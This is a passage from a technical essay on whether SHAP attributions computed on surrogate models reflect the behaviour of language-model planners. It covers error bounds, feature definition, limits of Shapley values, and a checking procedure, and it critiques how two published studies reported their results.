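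The size of the changes matters. If they are too large, the relation between weights and probability may curve, and if they are too small, random variation in the answers drowns out the effect. With n queries, d factors, residual variance σ² and a matrix H that describes the curvature, LAMP approximates the error for changes of size δ as

$$\frac{\lVert H\rVert^2\delta^4}{36} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\delta^{d}}$$

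The first term is the error from curvature and the second the error from noise. Their sum is smallest at

$$\delta^* = \left(\frac{9\,d\,\sigma^2}{n\,\lVert H\rVert^2}\right)^{1/(4+d)}$$

LAMP discards changes larger than this. It normally groups the model's reasons into five factors, which makes the exponent 1/9, so doubling the number of queries shrinks the best size by only 7 per cent.

Chen and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that many language models have "locally linear decision landscapes". Across four language models and three datasets, the linear surrogates' average R-squared ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, leaving 58 to 84 per cent of the variation unexplained. LIME surrogates fitted to words had a similar range, 0.14 to 0.46. Some of the unexplained variation may be randomness in the stated probabilities.

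In a further test, a language model rewrote the original texts to strengthen or weaken certain factors. LAMP's surrogate predicted the new probabilities better than always guessing 0.5 or always guessing the average, so the coefficients carry over to some extent from changed weights to changed texts. Three gastroenterologists judged whether the direction of each coefficient made sense in medical cases. Their agreement with LAMP ranged from 46 per cent for Mistral Large to 70 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, and they agreed with one another 64 per cent of the time. Like other human judgements, theirs measure whether an explanation is plausible.

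The main limitation of LAMP is that its coefficients show only whether a model's stated probability is consistent with its stated reasons. For the robot, the planner might output a weight of 0.6 for the locked door in its decision. LAMP would change this weight to 0.5 or 0.7 and query the planner again, while the door in the prompt stayed locked. To find out whether the plan depends on the lock, the analyst has to change the lock in the prompt.

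### No study of the full procedure on subgoals

No published study appears to have recorded a language model's subgoals, trained a surrogate to predict them from the facts in the prompt, and computed SHAP values on that surrogate. The table compares the four studies with the surrogate that Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues built to generate subgoals cheaply:

| Study | Output | Surrogate | Attributions | Comparison with the language model |
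|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Medical estimate | Linear regression | SHAP, for heart disease | R-squared on the data used for fitting |
| Liu and colleagues | Label or short answer | Smaller language model | KernelSHAP and LIME | Accuracy on altered prompts, effect of removing examples |
| Rezaee and colleagues | Sentence of the reply | Energy-based network | Trained selection of sentences | Replies with and without the selected sentences |
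| Chen and colleagues | Stated probability | Local linear regression | Regression coefficients | Probabilities for rewritten texts |
| Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues | Subgoals | Correct list with random errors | None | Overall error rate |

Han and colleagues show that the procedure is practical when the output is a number, and that it can reveal important details such as an obsolete adjustment for race. Their results don't show how well a surrogate would predict subgoals. A risk estimate can rise gradually with age, but a planner may switch subgoals when a single fact changes, which a linear surrogate would represent badly. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues collected subgoals from real language models, but their surrogate doesn't model how the choice of subgoal depends on the scene.

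These studies also don't directly compare SHAP values from a trained surrogate with Shapley values obtained by querying the same language model. Liu and colleagues come closest, but their surrogate is another language model that was not trained on the target's answers. A first test on kidney function would need few calls, because the prompt contains only age, sex, creatinine and race, which gives 16 coalitions per patient. With one baseline and ten replies per coalition, direct Shapley values for 100 patients would take at most 16,000 calls, fewer than the 20,000 that Han and colleagues made to each model to build the surrogate.

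## When the surrogate's attributions hold for the language model

SHAP values calculated on a surrogate can differ from the Shapley values obtained by querying the language model directly. Because Shapley values are linear, the difference is exactly the Shapley values of the surrogate's errors on the coalitions.

### How far off an attribution can be

Let h be the language model and g the surrogate, and let d(S) = v_g(S) − v_h(S) be the surrogate's error on coalition S. The surrogate's value function is the language model's plus this error, so by linearity

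$$\phi_i(v_g) - \phi_i(v_h) = \phi_i(d)$$

The error in an attribution is therefore the Shapley value of the surrogate's own error. That Shapley value is a weighted average of the differences d(S ∪ {i}) − d(S), with weights that sum to 1. If the surrogate is never wrong by more than e on any coalition, no difference can exceed 2e, so neither can their average:

$$\lvert \phi_i(v_g) - \phi_i(v_h) \rvert \le 2e$$

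For example, we can explain the scene in which all three facts hold using the small tree that splits on the door and then on the key. The baseline is the scene in which none of them holds.

| Features present | Tree | Planner | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| L | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| K | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| L, K | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| L, B | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
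| K, B | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| L, K, B | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |

The tree's attributions are 0.60 for the locked door, 0.20 for the visible key and 0 for the blocked path. The planner's are 0.467, 0.217 and −0.083. Subtracting the planner's attributions from the tree's gives 0.133, −0.017 and 0.083, which are the Shapley values of the error column.

The largest error is 0.20, so the bound is 0.40. The planner's attribution for the locked door must therefore be at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, but the bound doesn't determine the sign for the key or the path. An analyst who trusted the tree would conclude that the blocked path has no effect on the plan, although clearing it would raise the planner's probability of fetching the key from 0.70 to 0.90.

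The surrogate's errors affect its attributions only if they vary between coalitions. A surrogate whose output is 0.15 too high for every coalition still has correct attributions, because the constant cancels when one output is subtracted from another. The analyst can therefore replace 2e with the difference between the highest and lowest signed errors, here 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves similar bounds for a family of methods that remove features. For n features, its bound on the combined attribution error (the square root of the sum of squared errors) is 2√n·e, which agrees with 2e per feature. The bound is the same for the simpler method that removes each feature once from the full scene, so in the worst case, averaging over coalitions does not reduce the error from a bad surrogate.

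A small average error does not guarantee accurate attributions either. Another quantity that Lin and colleagues calculate implies that the combined attribution error is at most √(2/n) times the square root of the summed squared errors over all coalitions, where n is the number of features. For the tree, this limit is 0.216, which is closer to the actual error of 0.158 than the first limit of 0.69. But if the analyst knows only the root-mean-square error, the limit is 2.3 times that error with three features and 324 times with 20. With 20 features there are about a million coalitions, so large errors on the few with the most weight can distort the attributions while hardly changing the average.

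### Why held-out fidelity does not give the bound

A fidelity score such as R-squared is an average over test prompts, whereas e is a maximum over coalitions. The tree misses the blocked path altogether, yet its R-squared against the planner's true probabilities in the eight scenes is 0.885, which many analysts would accept.

The test prompts may also lack combinations that SHAP evaluates. The door-only and key-only trees both fit the log from the building with the key beside the locked door, so they would have zero error on any held-out part of that log. But SHAP also evaluates combinations missing from the log, and the trees are wrong on some of these. The door-only tree's largest error is 0.40, for a locked door with no key in view, where it gives 0.90 and the planner gives 0.50. The key-only tree's largest error is 0.70, for an unlocked door with a visible key, where it gives 0.90 and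 the planner gives 0.20.

Lin and colleagues also cover the case in which the analyst has checked the surrogate only in some region of inputs. Let Q be the share of the inputs SHAP builds for a coalition that fall inside that region, and e the largest error there. For probabilities, the result becomes

$$\lvert d(S)\rvert \le Q\,e + (1 - Q)$$

If e is 0.02 and 70 per cent of the inputs fall inside the region, the error can still be as large as 0.314. Almost all of that error would come from the 30 per cent of inputs the analyst did not check.

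Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that interventional SHAP relies on unrealistic inputs by design. In their example, a model's third feature is always the product of the first two, so replacing the third alone almost always breaks this rule. They also cite an attack in which a model discriminates on ordinary inputs but behaves differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP creates, so its explanations look fair. A surrogate's output on artificial inputs can be just as uninformative, even though nobody designed it to deceive.

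This problem is easier to fix for a language model than for a model of hospital records, because a language model will reply to almost any prompt, so researchers can write prompts that cover the unusual mixtures. The rest of the objection also applies to querying the planner directly, since its behaviour in a scene that never occurs can still affect the explanation of a scene that does. Lin and colleagues show that with a conditional value function, the surrogate has to match the model only on realistic inputs. However, the drawbacks of conditional attributions remain.

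### Surrogates that fit equally well but disagree

Suppose a second surrogate makes the tree's errors with the opposite signs, so it is 0.20 too low where the tree is 0.20 too high. Any measure based on the size of the errors gives both surrogates the same score.

| Model | R-squared | Largest error | L | K | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example tree | 0.885 | 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Surrogate with opposite errors | 0.885 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.233 | −0.167 |
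| Linear regression | 0.926 | 0.125 | 0.475 | 0.225 | −0.075 |
| Planner | | | 0.467 | 0.217 | −0.083 |

One surrogate attributes nothing to the blocked path, and the other attributes twice the correct amount. In general, two surrogates that are both within e of the language model can disagree by up to 4e on an attribution. The linear regression's largest error is 0.125, which could shift an attribution by up to 0.25, but its attributions are within 0.01 of the planner's because its errors mostly cancel in the average.

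Disagreement between two surrogates is a useful warning, because at least one of their attributions for a feature must be wrong by at least half the difference between them. Here the attributions for the locked door differ by 0.267, so at least one is off by 0.133 or more.

Agreement among surrogates is weaker evidence, because surrogates trained on the same prompts can share a mistake. For example, if every surrogate is a tree of depth two, none can represent an interaction among three facts. No surrogate can learn the effect of anything missing from the feature table.

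### Wording, order and other things without a column

The order of the sentences and the choice of words in a prompt can affect the language model's reply, but a surrogate trained only on the features "door locked", "key in view" and "path blocked" cannot represent these effects.

*PHRBENCH* (2026) tests how language models handle false statements placed before questions. One question asks how electronegativity changes down group 16 of the periodic table, where it decreases. When the prompt stated that electronegativity always increases down any group, one model accepted the claim. When the prompt stated that it increases down group 16 because the elements become more metallic, the same model rejected the claim and answered correctly. A column for "the prompt says electronegativity increases" would have the same value in both cases. These are single replies, so chance may explain part of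 the difference.

Leaving out the order of sentences biases the attributions if the order is correlated with a feature. Suppose that mentioning the key first raises the probability of fetching it by 0.15 in every scene, and the prompt-writing software mentions it first only when the door is locked. A surrogate that otherwise copies the planner perfectly would then attribute 0.617 to the locked door instead of 0.467. If the analyst shuffles the order at random, every coalition's value rises by the same 0.075 on average, and the door's attribution returns to 0.467.

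Randomising the wording removes the bias, but the explanation then describes the planner's average behaviour across wordings. To explain one particular prompt, the analyst should keep its wording in every coalition query. The analyst should also check how much wording matters, for instance by sending five paraphrases of the same scene ten times each. If the shares of replies differ between paraphrases by more than chance would explain, the surrogate needs a column for wording. The list of other facts in the prompt can also matter, as it did in Han and colleagues' study.

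Adding a column can also change the attributions of the others. Suppose the door is locked, the path is clear and two separate sentences mention the visible key, either of which is enough for the planner. If the analyst treats the two sentences as one feature, the door gets 0.55 and the key 0.25. If the analyst treats them as separate features, the door gets 0.60 and each sentence 0.10. The door's share rises even though the planner behaves the same way in both cases. Kumar and colleagues derive the same shift for duplicated features under a conditional value function, and point out that two fairness audits of one model could produce different figures for this reason. Even a perfectly faithful surrogate has this problem, so the analyst has to decide what counts as one fact before computing the attributions.

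### Whether a Shapley value answers the question

Even with a perfect surrogate, Shapley values may not be what the analyst needs. An analyst who wants to change the robot's plan needs to know what would happen if one fact changed. Removing each fact once from the full scene shows this directly, whereas a Shapley value averages that result with the fact's effects in other scenes.

A feature's attribution is an average, so it can be zero even if the feature matters. Suppose a blocked path makes a different planner 0.20 more likely to fetch the key when the key is out of view, but 0.20 less likely when it is in view. With only these two features, the blocked path's attribution is zero. The null player property doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that an irrelevant feature gets zero.

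*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a related criticism. It defines a relevant feature as one that belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the output, and shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can even outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

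Suppose a robot always asks for help if its battery is low, and otherwise asks only if the key is out of view. If the battery is low and the key is in view, the low battery alone guarantees that the robot asks for help, so the key is irrelevant in the paper's sense. But if all four combinations are equally common in the background data, the low battery gets a SHAP value of 0.375 and the visible key gets −0.125. The negative value correctly reflects that a visible key makes asking for help less likely on average, but it doesn't measure whether the key was needed to guarantee this decision. An analyst who wants to know which facts were sufficient for the decision can instead look for minimal sets of facts that guarantee it, such as the low battery here.

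Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about methods that, like SHAP, satisfy efficiency and a form of linearity. They consider someone who uses an attribution to infer how a model behaves near the current input. Take two planners that respond only to the battery's charge, with a baseline of 0:

| Battery charge | Planner A | Planner B |
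|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 (current scene) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The battery has an attribution of 0.50 for both planner A and planner B, but a little more charge makes fetching the key more likely with A and less likely with B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that models with identical attributions can be constructed for any two such local behaviours, so a test based only on the attribution does no better than random guessing in the worst case.

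The theorem assumes that the feature can take a range of values near the current one, that the baseline lies outside this range, and that the class of possible models is rich enough. Most neural networks meet the last condition. The theorem applies to battery charge, at least if it has more than a few levels, but not directly to a yes-or-no fact such as the lock. Nor does it apply to a model known to be linear, though using a linear surrogate doesn't make the language model linear.

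Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether their worst-case result matters in practice. They trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and checked whether the attribution predicted the effect on the output. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and at identifying features that had little effect on it. On simple tabular data, methods that use only the model's behaviour very close to the input sometimes did better.

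They recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model repeatedly to carry it out. A surrogate reduces the number of queries to the language model. The analyst can evaluate the surrogate at all ten levels of battery charge, see where the probability rises or falls, and check only the interesting points against the language model. The surrogate is useful for this kind of question even without SHAP.

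### What an attribution says about causes and reasoning

When the analyst designs the prompts and randomizes whether each one describes the door as locked, nothing else in the prompt can account for an average difference in the replies. This supports the causal claim that describing the door as locked makes the model more likely to output "fetch the key" as the first subgoal. The claim applies to the model version, prompt format and range of scenes tested. Interventional SHAP values from an accurate surrogate support similar claims about how the facts combine. Logged prompts support such claims only if the analyst can rule out other explanations for the difference.

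A causal claim about the world needs different evidence, even when the surrogate is accurate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the surrogates closely matched prediction models for stroke patients. The auditing language model found 601 unexpected relationships in the eight prediction models without planted flaws, but only 11 per cent of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of variables. Much of what the prediction models had learned beyond established risk factors was apparently noise, and an accurate description of the models included that noise.

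Attributions also don't show how the language model arrived at its output. Two planners with the same eight probabilities have the same Shapley values, even if one compares several plans internally and the other repeats a phrase that often followed "the door is locked" in its training data. Lin and colleagues note that this is true of all methods based on removing features, because their attributions don't depend on the model's implementation. So an attribution of 0.467 for the locked door is not evidence that the planner reasoned that a locked door needs a key.

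Replies with the same outcome can differ in their text. *PHRBENCH* separates correct answers by whether the model accepted the false statement, avoided it or explicitly corrected it. An analyst could train the surrogate to predict such categories, but they would still describe only what the model wrote. Evidence about the computation that produced the text requires access to the model's activations, ideally with experiments that change them.

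### A checking procedure

The analyst should decide how much error is acceptable before looking at the attributions, then run four checks. The call counts below are for a planner with eight features.

To measure the surrogate's error on the coalitions, the analyst can draw 40 coalitions for each of ten scenes, with the same probabilities as KernelSHAP, and turn them into prompts. Collecting ten replies to each prompt takes 4,000 calls. Because the replies are random, the largest observed error will exaggerate the true largest error. If the true probabilities are near one half, the largest of 40 errors will usually be above 0.30 even for a perfect surrogate. The analyst can therefore send the ten worst coalitions another 100 times each and use only the new replies to estimate their errors. The sample may still miss the coalition with the largest error, so the result estimates e but does not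 bound it.

The analyst can also use the measured errors to correct the attributions. The attribution error is the Shapley value of d, so the analyst can estimate it by running KernelSHAP on the measured errors, then subtract the estimate from the surrogate's attributions. If the surrogate is good, d varies much less than the planner's output, so the same sample of coalitions gives a more precise estimate than running KernelSHAP on the planner directly.

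One check is to refit the surrogate with other random seeds, other samples of the training prompts and at least one other model family, compute SHAP values for each fit with the same background data and output scale, and report the range across all surrogates with similar fidelity. This takes no new calls to the language model. For the robot, comparing the tree with the linear regression would show that they disagree about whether the blocked path matters.

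One test is to change one feature at a time in 50 logged prompts, query the planner again, and compare the change in its replies with the change in the surrogate's output for the same edit. The attribution is the wrong prediction to test because it averages over many scenes. Some edits should change top features, and others should change features with low or zero attributions. Testing only the top two features would show that the tree exaggerates the effect of the lock, but not that it misses the effect of the blocked path. With three edits per prompt and ten replies to each version, including the original, the test takes 2,000 calls.

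The clinical audit shows why such checks are necessary even if the surrogate is accurate. The auditing language model reported 1,089 problems that a program could check against the prediction models, and 60 per cent failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failures described real but small effects. But 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the prediction model.

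One can check the surrogate's attributions by computing Shapley values directly from the language model for a few scenes. With eight features and ten replies per coalition, each scene takes 2,560 calls, and the standard error of an attribution is at most about 0.044. Three scenes are feasible, preferably including one on which the surrogates disagree. A difference of less than about 0.09 between a direct value and the surrogate's attribution could be due to chance.

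Three scenes can reveal a bad surrogate but are too few to show that one is good on average. Liu and colleagues used up to 50 inputs to check a whole task. Of the cases their screening accepted, 94 to 100 per cent were suitable, but it also rejected 3 to 24 per cent of the suitable cases. An analyst who needs accurate attributions would have to compare the attributions themselves instead of the accuracy on altered prompts.

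If a check fails, the analyst can add the problematic coalitions to the training data, allow the surrogate more interactions, or use direct values for the decisions that matter most. If the errors remain, the analyst should omit the sign of any attribution smaller than the estimated attribution error.

### Two examples of reporting

Zorlu and Colak (2026), in *A Robustness-Oriented Quantum–Classical Hybrid Machine Learning Pipeline for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, used SHAP on a surrogate for a simulated quantum classifier, which labels cell samples as malignant or benign. They trained boosted trees to predict the classifier's labels and compared the two on 171 held-out samples:

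| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same label | 97.1% |
| Rank correlation of the probabilities | 0.819 |
| Ordinary correlation of the probabilities | 0.906 |
| R-squared of the probabilities | 0.269 |

The last figure implies that the surrogate's typical error is 85 per cent as large as the standard deviation of the classifier's own probabilities, which is far too large for the sizes of individual SHAP values to hold for the classifier. Training on labels instead of probabilities may partly explain this error. The first figure alone would make the surrogate look nearly perfect. Zorlu and Colak rightly conclude that the attributions show "global rather than pointwise agreement" about which features matter.

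Their evidence for that global agreement is weaker than it looks. The surrogate's five most important features were also the top five in CatBoost, a conventional classifier that they explained directly. But CatBoost is itself an ensemble of boosted trees, trained to recognise the same tumours from the same eight features. The similarity may come from the data and the type of model, so it is little evidence about the quantum classifier. Computing Shapley values directly on the quantum classifier for a few samples would be a better test.

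*PHRBENCH* used boosted trees to predict, from 24 features of a prompt, how likely language models were to correct a false statement and then answer correctly. On questions outside the training data, the trees ranked a prompt that led to this response above one that did not about 85 per cent of the time. Total prompt length accounted for 21 per cent of the total magnitude of the SHAP values, more than any other feature. The paper warns that its SHAP values describe the fitted model and "should not be interpreted as causal effects".

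The warning is justified, because nobody varied the features independently. Total length is the sum of three other features, the lengths of the question, the false statement and the answer options. Together the four account for 42 per cent, but the way the trees split this among them is largely arbitrary. Longer prompts may also come from different subjects or contain harder questions. However, the warning appears only in an appendix. The main text says the features may "trigger" a correction and suggests basing interventions on the predictions. Anyone who wants to lengthen prompts to get more corrections would first have to vary the length of the same question and check whether the models' replies change.
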